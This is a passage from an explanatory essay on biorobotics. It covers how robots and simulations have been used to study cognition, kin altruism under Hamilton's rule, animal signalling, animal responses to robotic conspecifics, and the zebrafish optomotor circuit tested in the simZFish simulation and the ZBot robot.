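In *Extending the classical view of representation* (2000), Markman and Dietrich raise a more basic doubt about whether studying movement and perception can ever explain reasoning. They agree that robots can reveal surprisingly simple solutions. One of their examples, from Pfeifer and Scheier, is a robot that tells large cylinders from small ones by driving around them. Suppose its wheels are 10 centimetres apart and the inner wheel stays 5 centimetres from the surface. Around a cylinder with a radius of 5 centimetres, the wheels follow circles with radii of 10 and 20 centimetres, so the outer wheel turns twice as fast. Around one with a radius of 25 centimetres, the radii are 30 and 40, so the outer wheel turns only a third faster. The robot can classify the cylinders by comparing its wheel speeds, without an elaborate visual system.

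But Markman and Dietrich thought this approach had not explained higher cognition. Their reason was that the robot's representation of a cylinder gets its meaning from its connection with something outside the robot. An idea such as justice is not a physical object, and much of its meaning comes from its relations to other ideas, such as law and fairness. A theory that deals mainly with connections to outside objects will have trouble explaining ideas like this.

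Markman and Dietrich also argue that explanations can't work only from the bottom up, because knowledge changes perception. Expert radiologists, for instance, use different features of an X-ray than novices do. To explain what the expert sees, a psychologist first needs a theory of expertise. They conclude that cognitive science should add perception and action to its older theories without giving up symbols and lasting internal representations.

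Hoffmann and Pfeifer think researchers should start with simple behaviour and work upwards. The simplest cases are bodies that walk by mechanics alone, followed by reflexes like those of Braitenberg's vehicles. The next step is a creature that can predict what it will sense if it moves in a particular way, such as how a cup will feel when it closes its hand. It can then try out an action internally before doing it, which some philosophers regard as the beginning of thought.

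Hoffmann and Pfeifer's evidence for the middle of this ladder includes a four-legged robot called Puppy, which had to recognise the surface it was running on. It did much better when it took its own gait into account than when it used its sensors alone, and better still when it used several successive two-second stretches of running instead of one. Recognising a surface therefore depended on the robot's movements as well as its sensor readings. For the top of the ladder, they say that if a robot can recognise a glass, fill it and hand it to someone, it makes sense to say that the robot has the concept of a glass.

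That seems fair for glasses, but it doesn't answer Markman and Dietrich's point about justice. The posture experiment helps somewhat, because the robot and the toddlers could recognise the named toy in a new place even though, in the robot, the name was linked to the object only through the body. Something that looked like abstract knowledge did not need a separate, bodiless store. Even so, iCub received its words as ready-made symbols from the speech software. The Talking Heads invented their own words and categories, but their programmers had given them the ability to make symbols. All the words these robots learned were for things they could see or actions they could perform.

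## Robot populations and robots placed among animals

Morse and colleagues' robot stood in for a toddler, and its controller implemented the theory they wanted to test. Robots can also serve as laboratory equipment. Some biologists breed populations of robots to see what evolves, and others put a robot among live animals and record how the animals react. The robot's controller doesn't have to work like any particular animal's brain in either kind of experiment.

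### Sharing food with relatives

An animal that helps others at its own expense should leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't, yet worker ants spend their lives raising their mother's young. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how such altruism could spread. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene for helping can gain more copies through the relatives it benefits than it loses through the helper. This happens when

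rb > c,

where c is what helping costs the helper in offspring, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, meaning how much more alike they are genetically than two random members of the population.

In wild animals, b and c are hard to measure. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that the rule has rarely been tested, and hardly ever in vertebrates that breed cooperatively. In the long-tailed tits they studied, helping reduced the helpers' survival, but the researchers needed data from a long-term study to show this.

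*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an early experiment on altruism that used groups of ten robots the size of sugar cubes. A robot earned a point for itself by pushing a small token to a white wall. A large token needed at least two robots to push it, and earned a point for everyone in the group. According to Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots cooperated on the large ones at some loss to themselves. The experimenters could not set the size of this loss directly, because it depended on how easily the robots could find and push each kind of token.

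Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, solved this by measuring altruism in points. Eight Alice robots, each 4 centimetres tall, searched a 50-centimetre square arena for eight food items and pushed them to the white wall. In each robot, 33 genes set the 33 connection weights of a neural network. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept a delivered item or shared it. The robot earned c points for each item it kept. When it shared an item, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally.

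Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its points. The team varied relatedness by putting different numbers of clones in each group. In a group with six clones and two unrelated robots, for example, the chance that two randomly chosen members are clones is 6/8 × 5/7, or 0.54.

Suppose a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared item 4. In that group, a robot that shares gives up 1 point, while copies of its genes gain 0.54 × 4 = 2.1 points on average, so sharing should spread. The table gives the same calculation for all five kinds of group and shows what happened at this 1-to-4 ratio.

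| Clones in each group of eight | r | rb | c | Sharing after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | Almost none |
| Three, three and two | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1 | About half of all items |
| Six, plus two unrelated robots | 0.54 | 2.1 | 1 | Nearly all items |
| Seven, plus one unrelated robot | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1 | Nearly all items |
| Eight | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | Nearly all items |

The team tested five ratios of cost to benefit at each of the five levels of relatedness, with 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. In every case, altruism took over once r exceeded c/b. In the four combinations where the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half, and the populations differed from each other far more than in the other combinations, as expected if selection favoured neither choice and the level of sharing drifted at random.

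These borderline cases are the study's most precise evidence of where the switch occurs. The levels of relatedness were about 0.25 apart, so the other combinations show its position only roughly.

The scoring system also made the rule likely to hold. Points added up, so if a single gene had controlled sharing and nothing else, the rule would have followed almost from algebra. The algebra did not guarantee that the rule would hold with the robots' more complicated genetics. Biologists usually derive it by assuming that genes have small, independent effects, but it also held in the robots, whose genes often violated that assumption. When Waibel and colleagues introduced single mutations at the end of evolution, more than 40 per cent of them changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and nearly 60 per cent had effects that depended on another gene.

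It did not have to account for synergy, where two helpers together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. Waibel and colleagues say that synergy is common in nature and one of the main reasons biologists can't measure costs and benefits reliably.

A different task gave a similar contrast between relatives and strangers. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often. Robots paired with unrelated partners evolved to avoid helping, as shown by the fact that they helped less than they did by accident when the partner was invisible.

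### Nine hundred and fifty years of trials

Waibel and colleagues evolved their robots entirely in a physics simulation because physical trials would have taken too long. Each generation had 200 groups, and each group had ten one-minute trials, for a total of 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. In one physical arena, 500 generations of one population would have taken nearly two years, and all 500 populations about 950 years. In earlier work, the team had put evolved genomes into physical robots, which behaved much like the simulated ones.

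Evolving physical robots is possible if the population is tiny. Winfield describes how John Long and colleagues tested the idea that backbones evolved in ancient fish because a stiffer body swims better. Three tadpole-like robots swam towards a light in a tank, and the team made each new generation's tails by hand from gelatine. Stiffer tails did increase thrust. Using real water helped because the way a flexible tail pushes against it is very hard to simulate. But the experiment ran for only ten generations, and in a population of three, chance can easily have more effect than selection.

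### Lights that give away food

The Alice robots had no way of signalling to each other. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) gave simulated robots a blue light that others could see. The arena contained food and poison, which both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Robots gained points for time near food and lost points for time near poison. Each of 20 populations had 100 groups of ten robots, and the best-scoring fifth of each generation supplied the genes for the next.

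In one version, the lights went on and off at random. Robots that had found the food stayed there, so blue light became concentrated around it, and other robots evolved to approach blue light. The light revealed where the food was, although nobody had designed it as a signal.

In the other version, the robots' genes controlled the light. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away. To track what happened, Mitri and colleagues measured how well blue light predicted the direction of the food. They divided each robot's view into quarters, ranked these from most to least blue light, and counted how often the food lay in each. If w₁ to w₄ are those proportions, the information is

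I = 1 + (w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + w₃ ln w₃ + w₄ ln w₄)/ln 4,

which is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the same one, such as the bluest. The information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The food would give that value if it lay in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent. After that, the robots evolved to light up less, especially near food, and the information declined.

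It never reached zero, which Mitri and colleagues had not expected. They attribute this to selection against the light weakening as the light became less useful. Once blue light is a poor guide to food, few robots follow it, so a robot that lights up beside the food loses little. Support for this explanation is moderate, since only 11 of the 20 populations showed significantly stronger selection against the light when robots were more attracted to it. At the end, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues suggest that a similar process may explain why signals vary so much within many animal species.

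Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, then varied relatedness in groups of eight robots. Unrelated robots produced unreliable signals, while close relatives lit up mainly near food and were better at finding it. When the team made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer affected their success, which indicates that the advantage came from the signals.

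Field biologists often count how frequently an animal signals because they can't easily measure how reliable its signals are. In this experiment, that count would have been misleading. Among the cloned robots, populations that signalled more foraged much better (a correlation of 0.88), but among unrelated robots they foraged worse (−0.49). A robot that keeps its light on everywhere signals often but gives the others no useful information.

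### Do the robots evolve, or only represent evolution?

The wording of this research can make it hard to tell whether the robots were physical or simulated. Researchers often use "real robot" and "physical robot" interchangeably, and describe simulated robots as if they were physical. Waibel and colleagues write in their methods section that Alice robots were "placed into" an arena, although they explain earlier that the evolution ran in simulation. Winfield lists the experiment with small and large tokens as a study of ten physical robots, but also gives it a population of 1,000 evolving for 300 generations. That would take at least 30,000 group trials, so it seems more likely that the researchers used physical robots only to test the results.

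Calling only the physical robots "real" also wrongly suggests that evolution in a simulation can't be real. Selection needs things that vary, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of copies, and the genomes in the computer do all three. Selection among genomes seems more like chess, which is still chess when played on a computer, than like rain, which doesn't wet anyone when simulated. A physical Alice would run the same network with the same 33 weights, so moving to physical robots would change the world in which the genomes compete but not the genomes.

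Waibel and colleagues take this view when they conclude that a principle of natural selection also applies to synthetic organisms with heritable properties. Winfield quotes a similar argument from John Maynard Smith, who said that biologists have had only one evolving system to study and cannot wait for interstellar travel to provide another, so anyone who wants general truths about evolution has to look at artificial systems.

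Winfield, however, thinks that these experiments model artificial selection, not natural selection, and calls the process "robot husbandry". A person decides what earns points, as a farmer decides which cows to breed from. People also design the first generation, with its wheels, sensors and network, so Long's experiment could show a backbone improving but not appearing for the first time. Winfield still considers such work useful, since Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals to argue for natural selection.

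Whether the robots are a real case or only a model depends on what the experiment is supposed to show. They would be a direct counterexample to the claim that Hamilton's rule must fail whenever genes interact strongly, because they underwent selection with strongly interacting genes and the rule still held. They are only a model for the claim that ants share food because of relatedness, since the robots' food is not eaten and "sharing" it means that a program adds points to seven scores.

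A general result may also explain less than it seems to. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the most general form of Hamilton's rule applies to all natural selection, even when r is zero, and is so abstract that what it explains is open to debate. The signalling experiments are more informative because their outcome depended on particular circumstances, such as the lack of space around the food.

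### A robot fish beside a live one

Biologists studying what attracts one fish to another can program a robotic fish to make the same movements in every trial, which they cannot do with a live fish. *The Logic of Interactive Biorobotics* (Datteri, 2020) describes an experiment in which Ruberto and colleagues put a zebrafish in a pool with a robotic one behind a transparent panel. The robot was either a lifelike replica or a transparent model, and it moved in three dimensions, moved in two, or stayed still. In another condition, the fish saw only the rod that normally held the robot. The team measured the live fish's speed, acceleration, depth and distance from the robot.

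The live fish was attracted to the lifelike replica when the replica moved in three dimensions, but not when it was still. The fish was not attracted to the moving transparent model, so neither a fish's appearance nor its movement was enough by itself in this set-up. Near the moving lifelike replica, the live fish also swam faster and stayed closer to the bottom, so it may not have treated the replica simply as a companion.

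Datteri argues that such an experiment is not understanding by building. Researchers study a robot cricket in place of a real one to learn how the cricket might work. In the zebrafish experiment, researchers studied the live fish directly. The robot followed a fixed program, so its movements could not reveal how a fish decides where to swim.

The difference is easiest to see when the robot models a different species from the animal being studied. Romano and colleagues exposed locusts to sudden attacks by a robotic gecko, always from the same side. When the gecko later attacked from the front, locusts that had been attacked from the left jumped to the right more often, and those that had been attacked from the right jumped to the left more often. The experiment used a model of a gecko to study locusts. In *The methods of biorobotics*, Datteri says that these robots stimulate living things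 instead of simulating them.

The same robot can be used both to imitate animals and to influence them. In 2007 Halloy and colleagues reported an experiment with cockroaches, which tend to gather as a group under one of two shelters, usually the darker. The team replaced a few of the insects with small robots that carried cockroach scent. How long a robot stayed under a shelter depended on how dark and crowded it was. These mixed groups chose a shelter much as groups of cockroaches did. When the team reprogrammed the robots to prefer the lighter shelter, the whole group sometimes gathered there.

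The reprogrammed robots were a stimulus, in Datteri's sense. But the original program, which kept robots longer in dark and crowded places, was also a hypothesis about how cockroaches choose. The mixed groups behaved normally, which gives that hypothesis some support, although a few robots with a slightly wrong rule might have followed the majority. In *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”*, Datteri, Chaminade and Romano (2022) mention combining the two methods as a potentially fruitful strategy that researchers have rarely or never tried.

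### From robots to other animals

The zebrafish experiment shows how zebrafish react to a robot. Datteri calls a study "proximal" if its conclusions are only about how animals react to the robot, and "distal" if they also cover how animals react to each other. Distal conclusions are usually more interesting to biologists, but they need extra support.

Datteri's example is a study of starlings by Butler and Fernández-Juricic. They covered robots with the skins of dead starlings and put one near a live bird, which could see through windows in a barrier into an empty compartment. The live bird was more likely to look into the compartment when the robot gazed there than when it gazed at the bird. The researchers concluded that starlings recognise where other starlings are directing their attention.

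That conclusion follows only if the robot's gaze corresponds to a real starling's. This is hard to ensure, because starlings' eyes are on the sides of their heads, and a bird may not point its beak at what it is looking at. The researchers had to rely on theories about the starling's field of view and retina, both to aim the robot and to work out where the live bird was looking. If those theories were wrong, the bird might have been responding to the turn of the robot's body.

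The robot did not smell or sound like a starling, and such differences must not distort the result either. Comparing trials in which the robot does and does not gaze into the compartment removes only the influences that affect both equally. Suppose a bird looks into the compartment in 30 per cent of trials when a live companion gazes there, and in 15 per cent when it doesn't. If the robot's strangeness makes the bird look around more in both cases, the figures might rise to 40 and 25, and the difference would still be 15 points. But if strangeness makes the bird pay particular attention to what the robot does, the figures might be 50 and 15, and the experiment would exaggerate how much starlings follow each other's gaze.

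Datteri also wants researchers to state where they expect a conclusion to hold. For example, a paper may not say whether its claim about starlings' attention covers a flock in a field, though the claim clearly isn't meant to cover birds at 20 degrees below zero. Datteri and Tamburrini's requirement that experimenters watch for disturbances applies here too, since even the rod that moves a robotic fish can disturb the water.

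The most direct check is to repeat the experiment with only live animals. Halloy and colleagues could do this because they were studying where the group ended up, and groups of cockroaches choose shelters without robots. With starlings, an experimenter would have to wait for a live bird to look in the right direction at the right time, and would lose the control that made the robot useful.

Sometimes the animals' reaction is good evidence that the robot reproduced the right feature. Honeybees tell their nestmates where food is by dancing. Michelsen and colleagues built a mechanical bee that performed the dance. They altered parts of the dance and counted the bees that arrived at food sources in different places. Where the bees went depended on the dance. Bees merely disturbed by a strange object in the hive would have had no reason to follow this pattern.

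Datteri says that many such experiments "create" a phenomenon, in the philosopher Ian Hacking's phrase, by establishing exactly when it occurs, but do not explain it. Michelsen's mechanical bee could show which parts of the dance matter to other bees. To explain how a bee's nervous system turns those movements into a flight path, researchers would still need a theory, which they could test by building a robot that follows the dance.

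## What a physical robot adds to a simulation

Michelsen's mechanical bee had to be a physical object, because live bees cannot follow a dance that exists only in a program. But researchers who build a robot to represent an animal could usually write a simulation instead, which would be cheaper and faster to run. Webb admits that the use of hardware is perhaps the most questioned part of biorobotics.

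Webb defends using physical robots mainly on the basis of the animal's surroundings. These make some behaviour possible and rule out other behaviour, so explaining what an animal does partly involves finding out what its surroundings are like. A programmer who simulates them includes only what already seems relevant, and represents it according to existing ideas about how the animal works. The simulation therefore tests the hypothesis only against difficulties that its author has thought of.

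A lobster may steer towards food by comparing the strength of a scent on its two sides. An obvious way to simulate this is to map the scent's average strength at every point in the sea, and a simulated lobster that follows the rule finds its food. A robot lobster following the same rule often failed in a real plume because the scent had gaps, which a programmer would have had to add to the simulation.

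A programmer may also be tempted to adjust the simulated environment. If the simulated lobster can't find its food, the model of the lobster may be wrong, but the programmer can still make it succeed by making the water a little calmer, and a reader may not notice the change. Webb thinks this is less likely when a robot is tested in real water.

A program can also be more precise than anything in nature. A simulated pencil that starts exactly upright will stand on its point forever unless someone adds a disturbance, whereas a real pencil falls over. A simulated controller may depend on a precision that no nerve cell has. A researcher who uses real water also doesn't have to model it or check that the model is accurate.

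Webb's argument concerns the stage before anyone knows about details such as gaps in a scent or wobbling pencils. Someone who already knows about them can add them to a program.

### A toy that walks and robots that make heaps

Tad McGeer's passive dynamic walker, which walks down a slope without a motor, came partly from a simulation, so it is a less perfect example than it seems of something only a machine could reveal. According to *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (1998), McGeer was inspired by walking toys and by a simulation of swinging legs as a double pendulum, and then looked for designs that walked stably.

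Stable here means that small disturbances shrink over time. If a bump puts a leg 5 degrees off its usual angle and each step multiplies the error by 0.6, the error is 3 degrees after one step and 0.4 after five. If each step multiplies it by 1.2 instead, the error passes 12 degrees after five steps and the walker is likely to fall.

McGeer's machines had four legs, arranged in side-by-side pairs so that the machines could not fall sideways. When McGeer did the calculations for a walker that could fall sideways, he found only unstable gaits, and Fowble and Kuo later found no stable ones in simulation. The 1998 paper then described a simple toy that cannot stand upright in any position but walks stably downhill.

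*Prediction of stable walking for a toy that cannot stand* reports that a simple mathematical model, loosely based on the toy, also walks stably, so the toy's behaviour is consistent with the laws of mechanics. The earlier modellers had studied other designs. Kuo, for example, used a similar model but did not let it steer, that is, turn left or right as it walked. Someone who relied on the earlier calculations might have concluded that a walker free to fall sideways always needs control.

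The walkers' relevance to human walking is less clear. Webb quotes McGeer's view that a simple model with knees probably "has much to say about walking in nature". But people use their muscles when they walk, and the walkers can't show how much of that work gravity could do instead.

In the mid-1990s Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst put small wheeled robots in an arena scattered with polystyrene cubes. The robots were programmed only to turn away from obstacles, yet they eventually pushed most of the cubes into heaps. This happened because their sensors faced outwards on either side of the front, leaving a gap between them. A robot could not detect a cube straight ahead if it was narrower than the gap, so it pushed the cube along. When the robot detected another cube to one side, it turned away and left the first cube next to the second. A sensor in the middle of the front would have prevented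 this, because the robot would have avoided the cubes instead of pushing them.

A programmer could easily reproduce the heaps by putting the sensors in the right places and letting the cubes slide. But someone simulating obstacle avoidance would have had little reason to make the obstacles movable.

Beckers and colleagues, who built robot "ants" that Webb discusses, argued that the interactions a robot can exploit in the real world "cannot be matched by any practical simulation environment". That is too strong as a general rule. Jakobi's 300-line simulation left out nearly everything about a real maze, and the network that evolved in it still took the correct turning every time. But Jakobi knew beforehand which interactions the task needed.

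### Real physics can be the wrong physics

Using a robot does not guarantee that its surroundings are like the animal's. One robot in Webb's survey models how the nematode worm *C. elegans* finds the source of a chemical, but it follows light instead of a chemical. Its builders chose the light much as a programmer would choose a map of the scent in a simulation. The substitution is probably harmless for a worm, because at its size a scent in water stays in one continuous patch. But the scent a lobster follows breaks up into drifting patches, and light does not, so testing the lobster robot with light would have hidden the most important fact about its task.

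The robot's body is a model too. Webb notes that most robot sensors and motors differ from an animal's in precision, range and speed of response. One engineer who based a robot on the cockroach thought builders work with "fundamentally different" tools and materials from nature's, especially for producing movement. Joseph Ayers, who has worked on robot lobsters, thought engineers could readily design parts that work on the same principles as living ones. Webb suspects the truth is somewhere in between, and quotes a warning from Randall Beer and colleagues that builders must still make sure the robot's physical properties match the animal's wherever they affect the question being studied.

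Some differences in size are easy to correct for. A freely swinging leg behaves roughly like a pendulum, which takes

T = 2π√(L/g)

to swing forwards and back, where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A leg of 25 centimetres takes about 1 second and a leg of 1 metre about 2 seconds. Someone who builds a walker at a quarter of human size can therefore expect it to step twice as fast, and can allow for this when comparing it with a person.

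Other differences change the problem itself. A fly can walk up a wall using sticky pads on its feet. If an engineer built an exact copy 100 times as long, its pads would have 10,000 times the area, but it would weigh a million times as much, so it would have only a hundredth of the grip for its weight. The copy would fall off the wall because of its size, so the engineer could not learn anything about flies from the fall.

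Builders often can't make a robot the same size as the animal it copies. Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues (2026) explain in *Swimming with robots* that small fish are particularly hard to copy because motors lose too much power as they shrink and electronics are difficult to miniaturise. A simulation can be any size and may also be more detailed than a robot. A two-wheeled robot, for example, has a much simpler body than a simulated six-legged insect. But the robot's wheels have to cope with friction and bumps, which the programmer of the simulated insect may have ignored.

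### One circuit in live fish, a simulation and a robot

Liu, Loring and colleagues (2025) studied the larval zebrafish in *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors*. They ran the same kind of circuit in a simulation and on a robot, and compared the simulation with live fish, so readers can see what the simulation and the robot each contributed.

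The team was studying the optomotor response, a reflex that helps a fish keep its place in a stream. When the current carries the fish backwards, the riverbed appears to slide forwards beneath it, and the fish swims and turns to cancel this apparent movement. Earlier recordings from the brains of live larvae had given the team a wiring diagram that fitted the response, but nobody can rewire a living brain to find out what each connection does.

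The team's simulation, simZFish, is a neuromechanical model, which joins a model of the nervous system to a physical model of the body and its surroundings. Three members of the team describe it in Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision-equipped robotic fish…* (2026). The model represents a six-day-old larva at its true size, 4 millimetres long and weighing 0.3 milligrams. Six simulated motors move its tail, and a camera on each side of its head serves as an eye. Four kinds of simulated cell respond to movement in different directions and send signals to neurons in the pretectum, a visual area of the brain. These neurons combine the signals from both eyes and drive other neurons that determine how often the fish swims and which way it turns. Larvae swim in short bursts and glide in between, so the model also has a gate that adds up its input and releases a burst of tail beats when the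 total reaches a threshold.

The first main result suggested that the fish relies on the lower rear part of its view. The response broke down when the team fed the circuit movement from the whole simulated eye, and returned when they used only the lower rear part. The whole view caused problems because the eyes face sideways, so a drifting fish sees different parts of the scene move in conflicting directions. If the four quarters of one eye's view give readings of +4, −3, −2 and +1, they add up to zero and the fish does not react, although one quarter contains a strong signal.

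Biologists already knew that this part of the view drives the response most strongly in live zebrafish, and had recorded pretectal neurons that respond to it. The simulation supplied a reason because it let the team change the lens and the connections from the eye at will, which would be impossible in a live fish and slow on a robot. In Duke University School of Medicine's *Robotic fish unlocks secrets of the brain-body connection*, the neurobiologist Eva Naumann, one of the project's leaders, calls this "evolution solving an engineering problem". That goes a little beyond the result, which shows that the arrangement works well for a fish with eyes on the sides of its head, but not that it evolved for that reason.

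The second result began when the team showed simZFish a pattern they had not used to build its circuit, in which the two simulated eyes saw movement in opposite directions. It turned far more than expected, while live larvae shown the same pattern barely turned. The wiring diagram fitted the earlier data but was evidently incomplete.

The neuroscientists then recorded tens of thousands of neurons in live fish by calcium imaging, which makes active cells light up under a microscope. They found several types of pretectal neurons they had overlooked, all of which receive signals from both eyes. Some respond to forward movement and others to backward movement, and forward movement seen by one eye suppresses their response to signals from the other eye. Adding these types made the simulation behave much more like the live fish, including when the two eyes saw opposite movement.

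Liu and colleagues say that the simulation "predicted" the new types of neuron, but Robohub's account suggests a slightly weaker claim. The simulation made a wrong prediction about behaviour, which led the team to re-examine a particular group of cells, and they found the new types under the microscope. This is still an impressive use of a model, but the revised circuit's success with opposite movement is not independent evidence, because the team revised it to fix its earlier failure there. New patterns of movement provide a better test. In a follow-up, *Functional connectivity constrained simulations of visuomotor circuits in zebrafish*, researchers put measured connection strengths into the model, which improved its response to movement of varying speed.

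### Fifty-eight seconds in a river

The team next put simZFish in a simulated river with a realistic bed. It eventually turned and swam upstream whichever way it faced at the start, though it could hold its position only against a gentle current. The simulation showed that vision could be enough for the task, at least in the river the team had programmed.

The team used a robot, ZBot, to test the simulation's network in a real river, where nobody had programmed the conditions. ZBot is 80 centimetres long, weighs 2.7 kilograms, and has two cameras, six tail motors and a small computer that runs the network. The team released it in the Chamberonne, a sometimes muddy river near Lausanne with rocks, drifting leaves and patches of sunlight, and measured how long it stayed in view of a drone overhead.

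| Condition | Time in view |
|---|---|
| Vision on | 58 seconds |
| Vision off, still swimming | About 37 seconds |
| Motors off, drifting | 20 seconds |

The middle condition is important because a robot that swims at random also stays in view longer than one that drifts. The seeing robot stayed in view 38 seconds longer than the drifting one. Swimming accounts for about 17 of those seconds and vision for about 21.

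The circuit slowed the robot's drift but did not stop it. If the robot covered the same distance before leaving the picture in each condition, the seeing robot moved downstream at about a third of the drifting robot's speed (20/58).

These figures also leave out about half the river trials, which the team discarded because of collisions or lost signals. This could have raised or lowered the averages. Suppose half of all runs would have lasted 40 seconds and half 80, for an average of 60. Long runs give a robot more time to hit a rock. If collisions removed three quarters of the long runs and a quarter of the short ones, the average of the rest would fall to 50. If those proportions were reversed, it would rise to 70. Either error would matter when the effect of vision is 21 seconds, unless the blind robot's average shifted by the same amount.

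The collisions are a good example of Webb's point, because a simulated river has rocks in the way only if someone decides to put them there. The team thinks the collisions probably happened because the circuit has no means of avoiding obstacles.

Auke Ijspeert, whose laboratory built the robot, called the result the first proof that visual circuits alone can keep a swimmer in place against a current. Biologists had long assumed that fish need the lateral line, a row of organs along the body that sense water flow, to do this. The robot has no lateral line, so its extra 21 seconds must have come from its cameras. This is good evidence that vision can help a great deal without a lateral line, but it doesn't show how much real larvae depend on each sense. In a review, Ijspeert and colleagues say more cautiously that the visual circuits "could contribute" to the behaviour.

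| Finding | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Why the lower rear view works best | Simulation, checked against earlier data from live fish |
| The first circuit turns too much when the eyes see opposite movement | Simulation, compared with the behaviour of live fish |
| Overlooked types of pretectal neuron | Imaging of live fish |
| Vision alone can be enough to turn and swim upstream | Simulation, in a gentle current |
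| The circuit still helps in muddy, turbulent water and changing light | Robot |

The robot showed that the circuit was robust enough to cope with conditions outside the laboratory, but none of the new facts about the zebrafish's brain came from the robot.

### The same robot in syrup

ZBot swam in real water, but the water did not affect it as it affects a larva. The Reynolds number, lU/ν, which Grasso used to compare scents in water, also measures a swimmer's momentum relative to the fluid's viscous drag. It is about 40 for a larva 4 millimetres long swimming at 1 centimetre per second, and between 64,000 and 160,000 for ZBot in water. ZBot therefore coasts when it stops beating its tail, while for a larva the water acts like a much thicker fluid.

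According to Robohub's account, the robot tests the circuit's logic, not the larva's exact mechanics. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain completely. For example, the team suggests that the robot coped with poor visibility partly because it could gather clear images while gliding. If so, the circuit's success depended partly on how the robot moved through the water, and a larva glides differently.

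The team later measured how much the difference matters by thickening the water with a cellulose salt, as Robohub's *Intermittent swimming promotes the energy efficiency of fish-like robot movements* (2026) describes. In a liquid about 214 times as viscous as water, similar to fruit syrup, the robot's Reynolds number was between 37 and 449, a range that includes the larva in the example above. In a liquid about 457 times as viscous as water, the number was between 1 and 88. The robot travelled only a thirtieth as far in this thicker liquid as in water, but each burst still turned it by about 45 degrees, compared with 60 in water.

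A biologist could therefore use ZBot in ordinary water to get a rough idea of how sharply a larva turns, but not how far it travels. Before these tests, it would have been hard to know which measurements the robot's size had made unreliable. Thickening the water helps correct for the robot's size, but this can't be done in a river.

The same tests show how a robot's motors can affect a conclusion about animals. Swimming in bursts used less energy than beating the tail continuously, in both thin and thick liquids and at every speed the robot could reach with either method. One explanation is that a straight body meets less drag while it glides. The team proposed another, that motors waste energy when their load is too light. Suppose the tail must deliver an average of 1 watt. A motor running continuously under a light load might convert 20 per cent of its electricity into movement, so it would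 use 5 watts. If it instead delivered 4 watts for a quarter of the time, at 50 per cent efficiency, it would use 8 watts during the bursts and 2 watts on average.

Muscles, like motors, are most efficient at moderate loads, so the explanation may apply to fish. But the size of the saving depends on how quickly efficiency falls at light loads, which may differ between motors and muscles. Finding out whether a larva saves energy this way requires measuring its muscles.

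### Muscles and nerves in simulated flies and rodents

Neuromechanical models have a clear advantage over robots for studying muscles. A robot's builder can measure the torque and power of its motors, which is useful because such forces are hard to record in a swimming animal, but motors are not muscles. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews simulations of flies, mice, rats and other animals that estimate muscle activity, sensory signals and forces inside the body, often from recordings of movement alone.

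In the main method, called reverse simulation, researchers film an animal, work out its joint angles from the film, and make the simulated body repeat the movement. The program then calculates the forces needed to produce that movement. For example, if a forearm has a moment of inertia of 0.06 kilogram metres squared and speeds up by 50 radians per second every second, the elbow must supply a torque of 0.06 × 50 = 3 newton metres, ignoring gravity.

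The next step is harder because most joints have more muscles than they need. Suppose the elbow has two muscles that bend it and one that straightens it. Different combinations of activity in these muscles can then give the same movement.

| First bending muscle | Second bending muscle | Straightening muscle | Net torque | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
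| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

A program usually chooses on the assumption that the animal keeps its total effort low, so here it would choose the second row, which has the lowest sum of squares. But an animal that tensed all three muscles to hold its arm steady would be using something like the third row. The program would then reproduce the animal's movement perfectly but get its muscles wrong. Underdetermination therefore arises inside the simulation as well as in comparisons between a robot and an animal.

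Researchers have compared such estimates with recordings from real brains. DeWolf and colleagues replayed the movements of mice in a model of the forelimb with 50 muscles. They compared the estimated muscle activity with recordings from the mice and found that areas of the cortex involved in touch and movement carry information about posture and muscles. Aldarondo and colleagues trained a neural network to move a simulated rat as real rats had moved. The network's activity predicted activity in two regions of the real rats' brains, the striatum and the motor cortex. Those regions may therefore do the same kind of calculation as the network, turning a desired movement into the forces that produce it. But another network might predict the recordings equally well, so the match does not show that rats do the calculation in the same way.

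A robot could not have provided these comparisons, because it would have needed 50 artificial muscles that had the properties of a mouse's muscles and fit in a mouse's leg.

In forward simulation, researchers write a hypothetical controller, give it a simulated body and see what it does. One fly model combines sight and smell to avoid obstacles on rough ground. Another, which learned to walk and fly by imitating recordings of real flies, can steer through a valley by sight. A model of the worm *C. elegans* has a nervous system wired according to the map of the real worm's connections, and it zigzags towards an attractive target as living worms do.

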